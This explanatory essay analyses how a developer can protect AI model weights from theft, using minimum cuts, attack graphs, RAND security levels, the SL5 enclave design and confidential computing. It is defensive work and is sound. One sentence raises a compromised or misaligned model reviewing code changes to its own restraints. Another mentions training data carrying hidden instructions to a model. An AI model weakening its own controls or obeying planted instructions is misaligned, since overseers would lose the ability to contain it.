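The last row is the outer perimeter, where a company might put its controls by habit. No cut has fewer links, but this one costs over 50% more than the cheapest. Controls are expensive there because of ordinary traffic, as they are at the data hall's gateway.

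The top rows of the table are much closer together. Researchers load saved models every day, so guarding the link from the checkpoint store to the research network might take 8 staff-months instead of the estimated 6. The five-link cut would then take 22, and the cut in the second row would be the smallest, at 21. That two-staff-month error on one link would move three controls from the entrances of the research network to its two exits. The last row would keep its place despite almost any plausible error.

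It therefore helps to calculate the second-cheapest cut as well as the cheapest. Fleischmann and colleagues note that their result also gives the first almost-linear method for finding the cheapest source-to-sink cut that costs strictly more than the minimum. If the gap between the two is smaller than the likely error in the estimates, as it is here, someone who knows the systems has to choose from the resulting shortlist.

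Harris and Ross had the same difficulty with railways. They expected that assistants with little experience could do the calculation from worksheets, but they called estimating the capacity of a single line "largely an art" and left it to specialists. The cost of a control on model weights is probably harder to estimate, because it includes lost research time.

Sometimes the calculation shows that the exact value of an estimate doesn't matter. The previous section gave the option of spending 15 staff-months rebuilding the research network so that no weights could pass through it. Controlling the three links into the network takes 12 staff-months and blocks the same six routes, so the developer can drop the rebuilding plan without working out whether the 15 should have been 18.

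### Several copies, several exits and links that must stay

With the imaginary source, one calculation covers every copy of the weights. Ford and Fulkerson mention this reduction in a footnote to their 1956 paper. It also works for exits, which can all lead to a single imaginary point outside. If a checkpoint is backed up to site B by mistake, the mapmaker adds another infinite link, from the source to B, and runs the algorithm again. The smallest cut rises from 20 to 24.

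The reduction works only if every copy is forbidden to reach every exit. Suppose a developer licenses one model to partner 1 and another to partner 2, and wants to keep each model away from the other partner. Each source then has its own forbidden destination, and the theorem no longer holds. Ford and Fulkerson give a small network where the smallest cut that blocks every forbidden route has capacity 4, but the largest flow is only 3. A cut may still be the smallest in such a case, but there is no flow of the same size to prove it.

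Infinite cost also works for real links that the developer can't or won't control. *Modeling DDoS Attacks by Generalized Minimum Cut Problems* (Duan, Jafarian and colleagues, 2014) uses infinite weights this way in some of its constructions. In the example, a program can use 65 in place of infinity, because all eleven links together cost 64. A link that costs 65 then stays out of the smallest cut whenever there is a cut without such links. If the smallest cut still costs more than 64, some route consists entirely of links that the developer can't or won't control.

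The route for customers' answers could easily be impossible to close. The 5 staff-months on I–P are for building a control that lets answers through and holds weights back. If no such control exists, I–P gets an infinite cost and the cut moves to P–outside, at 6 staff-months. But P–outside has the same problem, because answers have to cross it too. If both links have infinite cost, the example network has no cut with a finite cost. The developer can still close the other seven routes, for 15 staff-months, and then has to limit how much passes through the one that remains.

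The problem stays as easy as before if the developer rules out cutting particular links. It becomes much harder if the developer requires only that two points stay connected by some route, as the next section discusses.

### Which of several equal cuts

You can test whether a network has only one cheapest cut by comparing two searches. The algorithm's last search starts at the source and finds the cheapest cut nearest to the weights. A similar search backwards from the outside finds the cheapest cut furthest from them. In the example, both searches return the same five links, so no other cut costs 20. If the results differ, the developer can choose among cuts that cost the same.

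One reason to prefer the cut nearest to the weights is that the map is never quite complete. A cut fails if a link missing from the map leads from the weights' side to the other side. The outer perimeter leaves all eight points of the example network on the weights' side, so an unrecorded connection from any of them to the internet is a way out. The cut at 20 leaves only T, C and I on that side. If a laptop has an unrecorded second internet connection, the perimeter fails, but the inner cut still holds because the weights never reach the laptop.

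R–L, R–E, C–B and I–P form the nearest cut to the weights among the sixteen four-link cuts. It is also the cheapest of the sixteen, though on another map the nearest and cheapest cuts could differ. There is always a nearest cut among the smallest ones, because if two of them cross, the points on the weights' side of both define a third cut of the same size that is nearer than either.

### How many layers a network allows

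A developer may want more than one complete cut, so that the weights stay in if a control fails. Two cuts count as separate layers only if they share no link. The largest possible number of layers equals the number of links on the shortest route, by a companion to the max-flow min-cut theorem that Fulkerson credits to Robacker. This result swaps the roles of routes and cuts in Menger's theorem, which states that the largest number of routes that share no link equals the number of links in the smallest cut.

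There can't be more layers than there are links on the shortest route, because each layer has to block that route using at least one link that no other layer uses. In the example network, C–B–outside and I–P–outside have two links each, so a third layer is impossible. The routes through the research network have three links, but a third layer there would leave the backup route open, so it wouldn't be a cut.

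Fulkerson's proof also shows how to build the layers. Each point's number is the fewest controllable links that the weights must cross to get there. The training cluster, checkpoint store and inference fleet get 0. The research network, backup site and API gateway get 1. The laptops, the proxy and the outside get 2. The first layer consists of the links that lead from 0 to a higher number, and the second consists of the links that lead from 0 or 1 to 2.

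| Layer | Links | Cost (staff-months) |
|---|---|---|
| First | T–R, C–R, I–R, C–B, I–P | 20 |
| Second | R–L, R–E, B–outside, P–outside | 26 |

The first layer is the cheapest cut again. The second costs more because the first uses the cheap links on the two short routes. No other pair of layers in this network costs less than 46 in total. The links L–outside and E–outside are in neither layer. Controls there would add a third barrier to the research routes but would not protect the other two routes.

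Links that the developer can't control count as zero in this calculation, and Fulkerson's theorem still applies. If the link from the API gateway to the outside has to stay as it is, the route I–P–outside has only one controllable link, and the network drops to one layer. The developer could restore the second layer only by adding another controllable link to that route.

The developer can also make a rough check of how many layers fit without searching for the shortest route. The number of links in the smallest cut, multiplied by the number on the shortest route, can't exceed the number of links on the map, an inequality that Fulkerson traces to Moore and Shannon. The example has eleven links and its smallest cut has four, so at most two layers fit. Whether the second layer is worth its 26 staff-months depends on how likely the two are to fail together, which the numbers on this map don't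 measure.

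## What if an attack step needs several things at once, or some routes must stay open?

Suppose the developer in the example network releases a checkpoint from the store only when two of three approvers agree. A thief then has to take over or bribe two of them. The developer can stop this by securing any two approvers, because the third can't release anything alone. Securing only one would leave two who could still release the checkpoint. If the three approvers take 2, 3 and 4 staff-months to secure, the developer needs at least 2 + 3 = 5 staff-months.

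The maps in the previous sections can't produce that answer. If the three links were side by side, each approver could release the weights alone, and the smallest cut would include all three links and take 9 staff-months. If they were in a row, all three approvers would have to agree, and the smallest cut would include only the link that takes the least work, at 2 staff-months. No other arrangement works either, because every route and every cut would need at least two links. By Moore and Shannon's inequality, such a map has at least 2 × 2 = 4 links, but there are only three approvers to put on it.

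A step that needs two things isn't always a problem. If a thief needs both an encrypted file and its key, and each can get out in only one way, the mapmaker can put the two links in a row, because blocking either one stops the theft. Such a step becomes a problem when one item belongs to several combinations, as each approver does.

### Attack graphs with AND and OR

Some attack graphs can represent these combinations. Wachter distinguishes graphs in which each point stands for the state of the whole network from dependency graphs, in which each point stands for a single condition or attack step. In a dependency graph, a step can go ahead only if all its required conditions hold (AND). A condition holds if any one of several steps brings it about (OR). The route maps so far are the special case in which every step needs just one condition.

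Suppose the developer wants copies of its checkpoints at the backup site after all, and encrypts them first. The link from the store to the backup site (C–B) now has to stay open. The encrypted file can get out over the backup site's internet line, which costs 7 staff-months to control. The key can get out through an administrator's emergency account, which costs 2 to secure, or through the key server's maintenance connection, which costs 3. The thief gets the weights from the backup site if the following is true:

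internet line AND (emergency account OR maintenance connection)

A minimal attack set is a set of items that is enough for a theft, but would not be enough if any item were removed. At the backup site, the internet line and the emergency account form one such set, and the internet line and the maintenance connection form another. Each of the three pairs of approvers is also a minimal attack set. The defender must choose controls that remove at least one item from every minimal attack set, which mathematicians call the hitting set problem. On an ordinary map, the minimal attack sets are the routes, and a set of links that includes at least one from every route is a cut.

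### Why the general problem is hard

*Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) shows that finding the smallest set of attack steps whose removal stops an intruder is equivalent to the hitting set problem. The task is therefore NP-complete, which means that a fast method for any NP-complete problem, including this one, would lead to fast methods for all of them.

The proof turns any hitting set problem into an attack graph. Each set becomes a separate chain of steps from the intruder's starting point to the goal, and each step is an attack named after one member of the set. The same attack can appear in many chains, and removing it removes every step where it appears. Removing a group of attacks therefore breaks all the chains exactly when their names include a member of every set.

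For the approvers, this construction gives three chains of two steps each, and the six steps share three names. An ordinary minimum cut would count three links, one on each chain, but securing two approvers breaks all three chains because each approver's name appears on two of them. Fast minimum-cut methods rely on counting each link separately, so they are no longer guaranteed to find the smallest set when securing one point removes several links in different places.

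The result concerns the worst cases, and many practical ones are manageable. A developer choosing among 30 possible controls has about a billion combinations, and a computer can check them all. For each one, it deletes the steps that the controls prevent and tests whether the intruder can still reach the goal, which is quick. The size of the graph can be a bigger problem. Jha and colleagues modelled a network of five machines, including the intruder's own, with eight kinds of attack. Because each point stood for a state of the whole network, the graph had 5,948 points and 68,364 links.

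Even a small graph can have too many attack sets to list. If a theft has 20 stages with two alternatives each, the graph has only 40 links but over a million minimal attack sets.

### Finding a good set of controls

The simplest method is greedy. At each round, it removes the attack that appears in the most attack sets still intact. Jha and colleagues proved that the result is never larger than the smallest possible set multiplied by

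1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d,

where d is the largest number of attack sets that any one attack appears in. If d is 100, the greedy answer can be at most about 5.2 times too large.

The greedy method can pick more controls than necessary. Suppose there are six attack sets. One control breaks sets 1, 2 and 3, another breaks 4, 5 and 6, and a third breaks 1, 2, 4 and 5. The greedy method picks the third control first because it breaks the most sets, then needs both of the others to break sets 3 and 6. It uses three controls, although the first two would be enough.

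Jha and colleagues first choose which attacks to remove, then choose the measures that will remove them. This can also waste effort, because the smallest set of attacks might contain one that takes a 10-month rebuild to prevent, while a one-month firewall change would prevent two other attacks and protect the network equally well. *Cost Minimization of the Attack Graph for Thwarting Network Attacks* avoids this by giving each measure a cost and finding the set of measures with the lowest total cost in a single calculation, called an integer program.

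For the approvers, let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be 1 if the developer secures that approver and 0 if not. The integer program is to minimise

2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₃

subject to x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1.

A solver usually starts by allowing fractions. The lowest cost that meets all three conditions is then 4.5, with every x set to one half. Nobody can half-secure an approver in this model, but the result proves that no real plan costs less than 4.5. Since the costs are whole numbers, a real plan must cost at least 5. Securing the two cheapest approvers costs 5, so it is the best choice.

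On an ordinary map, the max-flow min-cut theorem guarantees that allowing fractions of a control never gives a cheaper answer. Here it does, and in larger problems rounding up may not close the gap. The solver then splits the problem into two versions, one with a particular control and one without it, and keeps splitting those. It discards any version whose lower bound is above the cost of the best plan found so far. This can take a long time, but if it finishes, the answer is exact.

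*Efficient Minimum-Cost Network Hardening via Exploit Dependency Graphs* (Noel, Jajodia and colleagues, 2003) sets up the calculation another way, using a dependency graph to choose which initial conditions to change. These are facts about the network that hold before an attack begins. A defender can change them directly, whereas an intruder may be able to get around a measure aimed at a later step. The method works backwards from the intruder's goal, replacing each condition with the steps that could produce it and each step with the conditions it needs, until only initial conditions remain.

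For the encrypted backups, this gives the expression above. The developer can make it false by controlling the internet line, which takes 7 staff-months, or by closing both ways to the key, which takes 5. In the previous section, keeping unencrypted weights at the backup site raised the smallest cut of the whole example network from 20 staff-months to 24. With encryption, the smallest cut is 22, not counting the work of encrypting the files.

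When the expression is too long to work out by hand, a program called a satisfiability solver can search it. Given a budget, the solver either finds initial conditions that keep the intruder from the goal or proves that none within the budget do. The developer can lower the budget until the solver finds no plan, and the last plan it found is the cheapest.

### Networks of log-in rights

Log-in rights create some of the largest attack graphs in ordinary companies. In an identity snowball attack, the intruder moves from a computer to the accounts logged in there, then to the groups those accounts belong to and the machines those groups administer. Each step needs only one thing, so ordinary links can represent these routes.

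In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) mapped these rights in one large organisation over eight and a half days in March 2007. The graph had 351,919 points (machines, accounts and groups) and about 4.5 million links. They picked 1,000 machines at random from those that people had logged in to. From 981 of them, an intruder could have taken over more than 1,000 other machines.

A minimum cut needs something specific to protect, but Dunagan and colleagues wanted to protect the whole organisation, including ordinary desktops. Their program, Heat-ray, therefore looks for a sparse cut, which has a low value of

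(total cost of the links removed) / (number of pairs of machines separated).

A sparse cut splits the network into large parts by removing relatively few links. Isolating one desktop may require removing only one link, but it separates few pairs of nodes. Finding the best sparse cut is again NP-hard, so Heat-ray estimates which links matter most by sampling up to 1,000 starting points and counting how many shortest paths cross each link. This takes just under a minute.

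Nobody can assign values to 4.5 million links by hand, so Heat-ray starts by giving them all the same value. It proposes 900 changes, which an administrator can accept or reject. Rejecting a change implies that the link is worth more to the organisation than the security gained by removing it. A machine-learning model uses these decisions to estimate the values of all the other links, based on features such as how many accounts and machines each end connects to. Heat-ray then makes new proposals.

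The first round brought the number of dangerous starting points down from 981 to 453, mostly because some machines gave administrator rights to groups with thousands of members. After ten rounds it was 41, a reduction of 96%. Dunagan and colleagues had accepted 1,745 of the 9,000 proposals, and the whole process took less than three hours. They also tried simpler rules, which could make as many proposals of the relevant kind:

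| Method | Dangerous starting points per 1,000 machines |
|---|---|
| No changes | 981 |
| Restrict powerful accounts to one machine each | 776 |
| Remove administrator rights from the groups with the most members and machines | 503 |
| Both rules together | 240 |
| Heat-ray, ten rounds | 41 |

The rule for groups found 167 groups that could lose their rights, compared with Heat-ray's 160, but on its own it left far more of the danger in place. A group's size doesn't show whether its rights connect two large parts of the network. These figures come from one organisation, and they measure the effect on the graph if administrators make every accepted change. Some risk will remain because people who administer important systems must log in somewhere.

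More recent work on Microsoft's Active Directory usually does have a specific target. Microsoft recommends sorting accounts and machines into tiers, with those that control the whole system in Tier 0. Accounts should not control anything in a higher tier, and administrators should never log in to machines in a lower tier than their own account. But people break these rules under pressure or forget to remove old permissions. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, a doctoral thesis by Quang Huy Ngo, cites a 2025 finding that about 70% of users in surveyed networks had at least one path to Tier 0.

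In Ngo's thesis, the scarce resource is the administrator's time. In one method, a program shows the administrator a complete attack path and prompts them to choose a link to remove. It repeats this until no path remains or it reaches its question limit. Finding the strategy that needs the fewest questions on average is #P-hard, a kind of difficulty associated with counting all the solutions to a problem instead of finding one, so Ngo uses approximations for large graphs. In another method, the program applies the administrator's answer about one link to every link with the same features.

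Real Active Directory graphs commonly have hundreds of thousands of points and millions of links, and they change as people log in and out. Ngo found that the best plan for a single snapshot performs poorly as the graph changes, so a plan should be tested on many snapshots. This matters for model weights even if only a few accounts can read them. If those accounts belong to the company's ordinary log-in system, everyone who can take them over has a route to the weights, and that group may change from day to day.

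### Blocking one connection while keeping another

The five-link minimum cut in the example network costs 20 staff-months and closes every link into the research network. If each control is a complete disconnection, staff can still use the internet, but they can no longer load saved models. Suppose researchers must be able to work with those models on their laptops. The links from the checkpoint store to the research network (C–R) and from there to the laptops (R–L) then have to stay open. The cheapest remaining cut has four links:

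| Link closed | Cost (staff-months) |
|---|---|
| Laptops to outside | 10 |
| Research network to proxy | 4 |
| Checkpoint store to backup site | 3 |
| Inference fleet to API gateway | 5 |
| Total | 22 |

This adds only 2 to the installation work, but it takes the laptops offline. If the same laptops need access to both the models and the internet, the developer can't protect the weights by disconnecting links, because those two connections together form a route out for the weights.

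Finding this cut was easy because there is only one route from the store to the laptops. Giving its links infinite capacity keeps them open, and the ordinary algorithm then finds the smallest cut. The problem becomes harder when several routes connect two points and the developer needs to keep only one of them open. Duan and colleagues call this the connectivity-preserving minimum cut. They proved that on maps with one-way links and n points, there is a constant c for which no fast method can guarantee a cut at most c log n times the smallest, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution.

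To see why, picture the connection to preserve as a corridor through a series of rooms. Each room has several doors, and at least one must stay open. Unwanted traffic can reach the doors through side passages, each of which leads to doors in several rooms. If a door stays open, the side passage behind it must be closed, which takes some effort. The task is therefore to find the set of side passages that leads to at least one door in every room and takes the least total effort to close. This is the set cover problem, which is the hitting set problem in another form, so it is about as hard as the problem with the approvers.

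Some cases are easier. Duan and colleagues show that fast exact methods exist for maps that can be drawn without any links crossing, though company networks with overlapping groups and permissions rarely look like that. If only a few combinations of routes would keep the necessary services running, the developer can also keep each combination open in turn, run the ordinary algorithm each time and choose the cheapest result. Three services with four possible routes each would take 4³ = 64 runs, but twenty such services would take about a trillion.

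A connectivity-preserving cut can't secure the route that carries customer traffic, because you can't cut every path from one point to another and also keep one open. That route still needs a control that distinguishes answers from weights, or a limit on the data rate.

### When the budget is too small for a full cut

The smallest cut in the first section's data hall takes 9 staff-months to close. Suppose the company has only 7. It could use all 7 to close the backup line and the connection from the serving machines to the gateway, leaving one of the three routes open, through the research machines. Stealing two terabytes would then take about 27 minutes instead of 24. The company could instead use 5 staff-months to close both internal connections to the gateway. Only the slow backup line would stay open, and the same theft would take about four and a half hours.

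A partial defence is therefore better measured by how much the thief can still achieve on the best remaining route than by how many routes are closed, because the thief can choose among those left open. If the concern is how fast the weights can be stolen, the task is to choose which links to close, within a budget, so that the remaining flow is as small as possible. This is called network interdiction, and it is much harder than finding a minimum cut because each link has both a cost and a capacity. Duan and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast method can guarantee an answer within any fixed multiple of the best one. A developer with a few dozen links can still use a computer to compare the plans within its budget.

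Jha and colleagues measure an intruder's chance of success instead of speed, assuming that the intruder makes the best choice at every stage. In their formula, the value V of a point is the highest probability of reaching the goal from there. Where the intruder chooses the next step, V is the largest value among the possible next points. Where chance decides, V is the average of those points' values, weighted by the probability of moving to each point.

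In one example with invented probabilities, an intruder had a 20% chance of taking over a database machine unnoticed. Monitoring that machine reduced the chance to 16%. Monitoring the connection between it and a neighbouring machine reduced the chance to 2.5%, because the intruder's best plan had been to break into the neighbour and continue from there unobserved. The calculation is useful for comparing two purchases, but its results are only as accurate as the probabilities used, and there is no past data for estimating the probabilities of new kinds of attack.

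An intruder may also change tactics once a defence is in place, so a plan designed against one attack strategy can fail against another. *Co-Evolutionary Defence of Active Directory Attack Graphs via GNN-Approximated Dynamic Programming* (2025) tries to account for this by training a neural network to approximate the attacker's strategy and using it to score a varied set of plans for blocking links. The attacker model and the plans then adapt to each other, which is meant to produce defences that don't depend on the attacker following one particular strategy.

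Where a route has to stay open, the developer can put decoys on it. A decoy is a machine or account that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any activity there is a warning. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* considers intruders who can't recognise decoys and intruders who can recognise and avoid them. In its experiments on fixed graphs, the defender had 10 decoys to place. Another of its models places decoys on every path to the target so as to give defenders as much time as possible between the first warning and the intruder's arrival.

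A decoy protects the weights only if somebody responds in time. If a thief in the data hall sets one off just before copying starts, staff have about four and a half hours to disconnect the backup line. If the research route is the one left open instead, they have only 27 minutes.

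## How can systems be redesigned so that fewer points need guarding?

The calculations so far treated the network map as fixed, but the developer can change the network's layout, which can change the smallest cut. In the previous section, researchers needed both saved models and the internet on their laptops, so no set of disconnections could protect the weights without taking one of the two away. A redesign can avoid this conflict by letting researchers use a model without receiving its file.

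### The example network with one gate

In the example network, the training cluster (T), the checkpoint store (C) and the inference fleet (I) each have their own link to the research network (R). Controlling all three links takes 12 staff-months. Suppose the developer replaces them with links to a new point, the gate (G), which passes all the traffic on to R. Controlling T–G, C–G and I–G takes 4, 6 and 2 staff-months, the same as the links they replace, and controlling G–R takes 5.

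That is less than the old link from the checkpoint store took by itself, because model files no longer need to cross. Researchers send a job to the gate, the job runs on the weights' side, and only the results come back. A control that recognises a few kinds of result is easier to build than one that must assess any file a researcher might want to copy. The minimum cut is now G–R, C–B and I–P, which takes 5 + 3 + 5 = 13 staff-months instead of 20.

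The developer can remove the backup link, C–B, next. It encrypts every backup before it leaves the store and keeps the keys in a hardware security module, a device that uses keys internally and never releases them. A thief who copies a backup then has a file that nobody outside can read, so the backup route no longer carries usable weights and the cut falls to 10.

| Design | Cheapest cut | Cost (staff-months) |
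|---|---|---|
| Original | T–R, C–R, I–R, C–B, I–P | 20 |
| With the gate | G–R, C–B, I–P | 13 |
| With the gate and encrypted backups | G–R, I–P | 10 |
| The same, but the keys can get out | G–R, C–B, I–P | 13 |

The last row matters because keys can often get out. If the emergency account and the maintenance connection from the previous section still give access to the key, the backup link returns to the cut. Closing that link takes 3 staff-months and means giving up the backups. A developer who needs the backups has to close both routes to the key instead, which takes 5 staff-months and brings the total to 15.

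RAND's measures for SL5 include an irrecoverable key policy, which allows no alternative access and no system for retrieving keys. The developer accepts that it might lose a model for good, since the emergency that destroys the original file could also break the hardware module that holds the backup's key. That risk makes it tempting to leave a recovery route open. A second module with the same key would reduce the risk, but the key would have to travel from one module to the other, and the map should include that transfer.

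These totals leave out the work of rebuilding. The gate saves 7 staff-months of controls, so if building it takes longer than that, the redesign takes more staff time at first. But it makes the answer less sensitive to errors in the estimates. In the original network, an error of two staff-months on one link could change which cut took the least work. With the gate, the estimate for G–R could rise from 5 to nearly 12 before guarding the research routes somewhere else took less work. A second layer also takes less work than before. With the gate and encrypted backups, two complete cuts that share no link take 28 staff-months, down from 46.

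The redesign concentrates risk in the gate. If the gate fails, all six research routes open, whereas a failed control on one of the three original links opened only two. The redesign also saves work only if the old connections are removed. If engineers keep their direct debugging line from the inference fleet to the research network, the developer has to guard it separately, which takes another 2 staff-months.

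### Fewer copies and narrower access

A gate can't protect a copy stored outside it. If somebody leaves a checkpoint on the research network, the developer has to guard that network's exits again, and the minimum cut rises from 10 to 18 (R–L, R–E and I–P). This is why RAND recommends keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored, access-controlled systems as early as SL2. It calls this centralisation a prerequisite for many other forms of security.

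At SL3, RAND adds dedicated devices for the weights and lets authorised users work with the weights only through software that makes illegitimate copying harder. That software offers only simple forms of access and uses as little outside code as possible, because any extra feature or borrowed library may contain a flaw. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the critical junctions, so every external interface needs specialised hardware.

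Narrow interfaces also somewhat ease the disagreement among specialists about how many people should have access to the weights. RAND thinks they can considerably ease the trade-off between security and productivity. A researcher who can run an experiment through the interface doesn't need permission to read the weights file. The trade-off remains for experiments that the interface's designers didn't foresee, since those researchers have to wait for a new feature or ask for an exception.

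In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said that the more complex a system is, the more places there are to attack it. Thiergart concluded that developers aiming for SL5 have to look for ways to "radically reduce complexity", and listed a drastically simplified set of training software as an open engineering problem.

### Controls on people and code

Some access to the weights will remain, but a developer can make it harder for a thief to use. Anthropic described several ways of doing this in May 2025. Under its two-party control, an employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Access that used to be permanent now expires automatically after a short time. These changes make a single stolen account less likely to expose the weights.

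How much this helps depends on how many people can approve each other's requests. With the previous section's three approvers, the developer had to secure two. With 100, it would have to secure 99 to rule out a corrupt pair. Probabilities give a less bleak picture. Suppose that each account has a 1% chance of being in a thief's hands, independently of the others:

| People with access | Chance that the thief has at least one account | Chance that the thief has at least two |
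|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |

With 100 people, requiring a second person cuts the risk by a bit more than half. With 20, it cuts the risk by about nine-tenths. Two-party control is thus an argument for reducing the number of people with access, not a substitute for it. (The 1% is invented, and accounts that share a login system don't fail independently.)

Anthropic also introduced allowlisting on its staff's devices, which lets a device run only approved programs. In the example network, this protects the laptops (L). Anthropic claims only that allowlisting, together with its monitoring software, blocks less sophisticated malware. RAND notes that some attacks misuse software already on the machine, so an intruder may not need to bring a new program.

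Change management protects the code that enforces the controls, such as the gate's software. For its most sensitive code repositories, Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes, names a team responsible for each critical part, and accepts only changes cryptographically signed by their author. To avoid slowing engineers down, it has Claude help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This seems sensible against outside thieves, but it is weaker if the thief is a model, because a compromised or misaligned Claude would then be helping to review changes to its own restraints.

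Anthropic wrote in the same document that it might eventually have to restrict weights to air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks. A detailed plan for doing that appeared ten months later.

### The weight enclave

The plan comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 and co-led by Thiergart. Its technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from frontier developers. The security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic contributed to the draft, though this doesn't imply they endorse all of it. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, version 0.1, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out the parts that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000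 people with a budget of up to $1 billion and knowledge years ahead of the public state of the art.

The design has two boundaries, one inside the other. The outer one surrounds the whole SL5 network, where the developer trains models and uses them internally. This network is air-gapped but can include several sites joined by encrypted lines. The inner one surrounds the weight enclaves, which hold only the systems that need direct access to the weights: those for training, inference, fine-tuning, and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model).

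Several rules keep the inner boundary small:

- Each enclave occupies a single physical facility, and no network connects one enclave directly to another.
- Enclaves run only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature. Nobody can write and run code interactively inside.
- Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave. Anything too large for the cap travels on encrypted physical media.
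- Sensitive operations on the weights need two authorised people, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group.

This design would remove most of the routes out of the example network. The internet proxy and API gateway would disappear, and the laptops would become terminals in secured rooms. An attacker would have to move the weights across the enclave boundary and then out of a network with no outside connection. The remaining routes would be mostly physical, such as carrying out a drive in a bag or bringing in a compromised device.

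The air gap also prevents a developer from serving outside customers. Thiergart asked in the 2025 talk whether a developer at SL5 could still run models for anyone. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is meant for a developer close to automating its own research, whose best models earn more through internal work than through sales. This does little for a company that depends on selling access. RAND's scheme for SL5 makes an exception for weights in production use, and RAND says that serving customers at that level needs further research. It recommends developing something like a hardware security module for machine learning, which would keep the weights inside, as such a module keeps a key, and release only the model's answers. Until that exists, a developer could keep its most sensitive models in enclaves and sell access to other models, whose route to the outside would still need its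 own cut or limit.

### What the enclave costs

The single-facility rule conflicts with training one model across several data centres. Each site calculates how the weights should change, and the sites then combine their results. A full set of these changes, called gradients, has one number for each weight, so it is roughly as large as the weights unless compressed. A line that can exchange uncompressed gradients every few seconds could also carry out a copy of the weights in a few seconds, so the developer can't slow the line enough to prevent theft without making it too slow for this kind of training.

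Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may make such training infeasible. They speculate that sites running reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) could instead exchange gradients once a day on physical media. If a run normally combined its gradients every 30 seconds (an assumed figure), a daily delivery would replace 2,880 exchanges with one, so the training method would have to change. They say it is an open question whether any long-distance line can be secure against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row, and that new evidence could change the rule.

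The enclave slows research because scientists can't try something, look at the result and change a line of code, as they are used to doing. The draft allows quick, less thoroughly reviewed work in the wider SL5 network, where models can also write and run their own experiments in confined environments with few privileges. This helps anyone who needs only a model's output, but it does less for interpretability and fine-tuning, which have to happen inside the enclave with signed code.

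In 2025 Thiergart warned that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, that government clearances take too long, and that frontier engineers don't want to move to the desert to be near a data centre. Under the 2026 draft, engineers would work in offices in places such as San Francisco, linked to the network by encrypted lines, and five levels of private vetting would replace government clearances. But the offices would have to meet the same physical standard as the data centres, which means no wireless devices, normally no windows, and interlocking doors at every entrance. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting without government help can be good enough against a state.

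Developers still need to bring in outside data for training. In the draft's design, this data first goes to a separate staging area, where automated systems look for content meant to sabotage or manipulate a model, and people review what those systems flag. Although incoming data doesn't carry weights out, it could carry instructions to a model or program that has access to them. According to the draft, the best available detection is not sufficient against sophisticated attackers.

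### Anthropic's restricted clusters

The clearest public sign that a developer is accepting such drawbacks came in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposed legislation to slow frontier AI development and described steps the company had already taken voluntarily. One is a set of highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic also intends to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets.

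This is centralisation, because a thief has fewer places to start from on the map if the most sensitive weights exist only in those clusters. Anthropic is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, which removes suppliers from the map, and it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei called that number representative of what AI-driven searches for flaws were finding across the industry. Any of those flaws could have been a link missing from the map or a hole in an existing control, so a cut calculated a year earlier might not have blocked every route to the weights.

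The company also delayed the start of pre-training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve protection of the weights and alignment of the model with human values, and that no incident had prompted it. More than 100 additional employees are moving to safety and security work. That adds nearly 140 staff-months over the six weeks, though only part of that time will go into redesigning systems.

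A six-week delay matters in this industry because, as Amodei points out, only a few months often separate the leading US companies. Anthropic's October filing for its stock market listing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect the weights, and warned investors that pauses could postpone revenue and leave the company behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. Smaller internal research continues during the six-week delay and makes up for part of the lost time, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes. But Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

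The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts, and that the company alone decides when its security is ready. The post accepts that something was probably moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That seems right, and it applies to the clusters too. The delay is decent evidence that Anthropic is spending time and money on protecting its weights, but it doesn't show outsiders how small the resulting cut is.

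### Chips that hide the weights from their own computers

Even inside a restricted cluster, a lot of equipment can read the weights. Each accelerator sits in a host, an ordinary computer with its own processor, operating system and administrators. Whoever controls the host can normally read what passes through it. The map therefore needs a link from every accelerator to its host, and from each host to everyone who administers it.

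Confidential computing is meant to block that link inside the hardware. In the form that Thiergart and colleagues want for weight enclaves, it works roughly like this:

1. The accelerator proves what it is and what software it has started, using a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This step is called attestation.
2. The weights arrive encrypted, and the accelerator shuts the host out of the relevant memory before decrypting them.
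3. The accelerator runs only signed code on the weights.
4. It encrypts anything confidential again before the host regains access.

The host, the storage system and the network then handle only encrypted weights, and the chips alone hold a readable copy. The keys also need guarding, as they did for the backups in the example. Answers still have to reach customers, so the link from the inference fleet to the API gateway stays in the cut.

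In 2024, RAND's specialists overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the strategic next step for protecting weights but was not yet ready for production use. By March 2026, commercial chips offered some confidential computing features, but Thiergart and colleagues listed gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code checking depended on a protected area in the host's main processor, so the accelerator could not enforce them alone. Commercial products also excluded physical attacks from their threat models.

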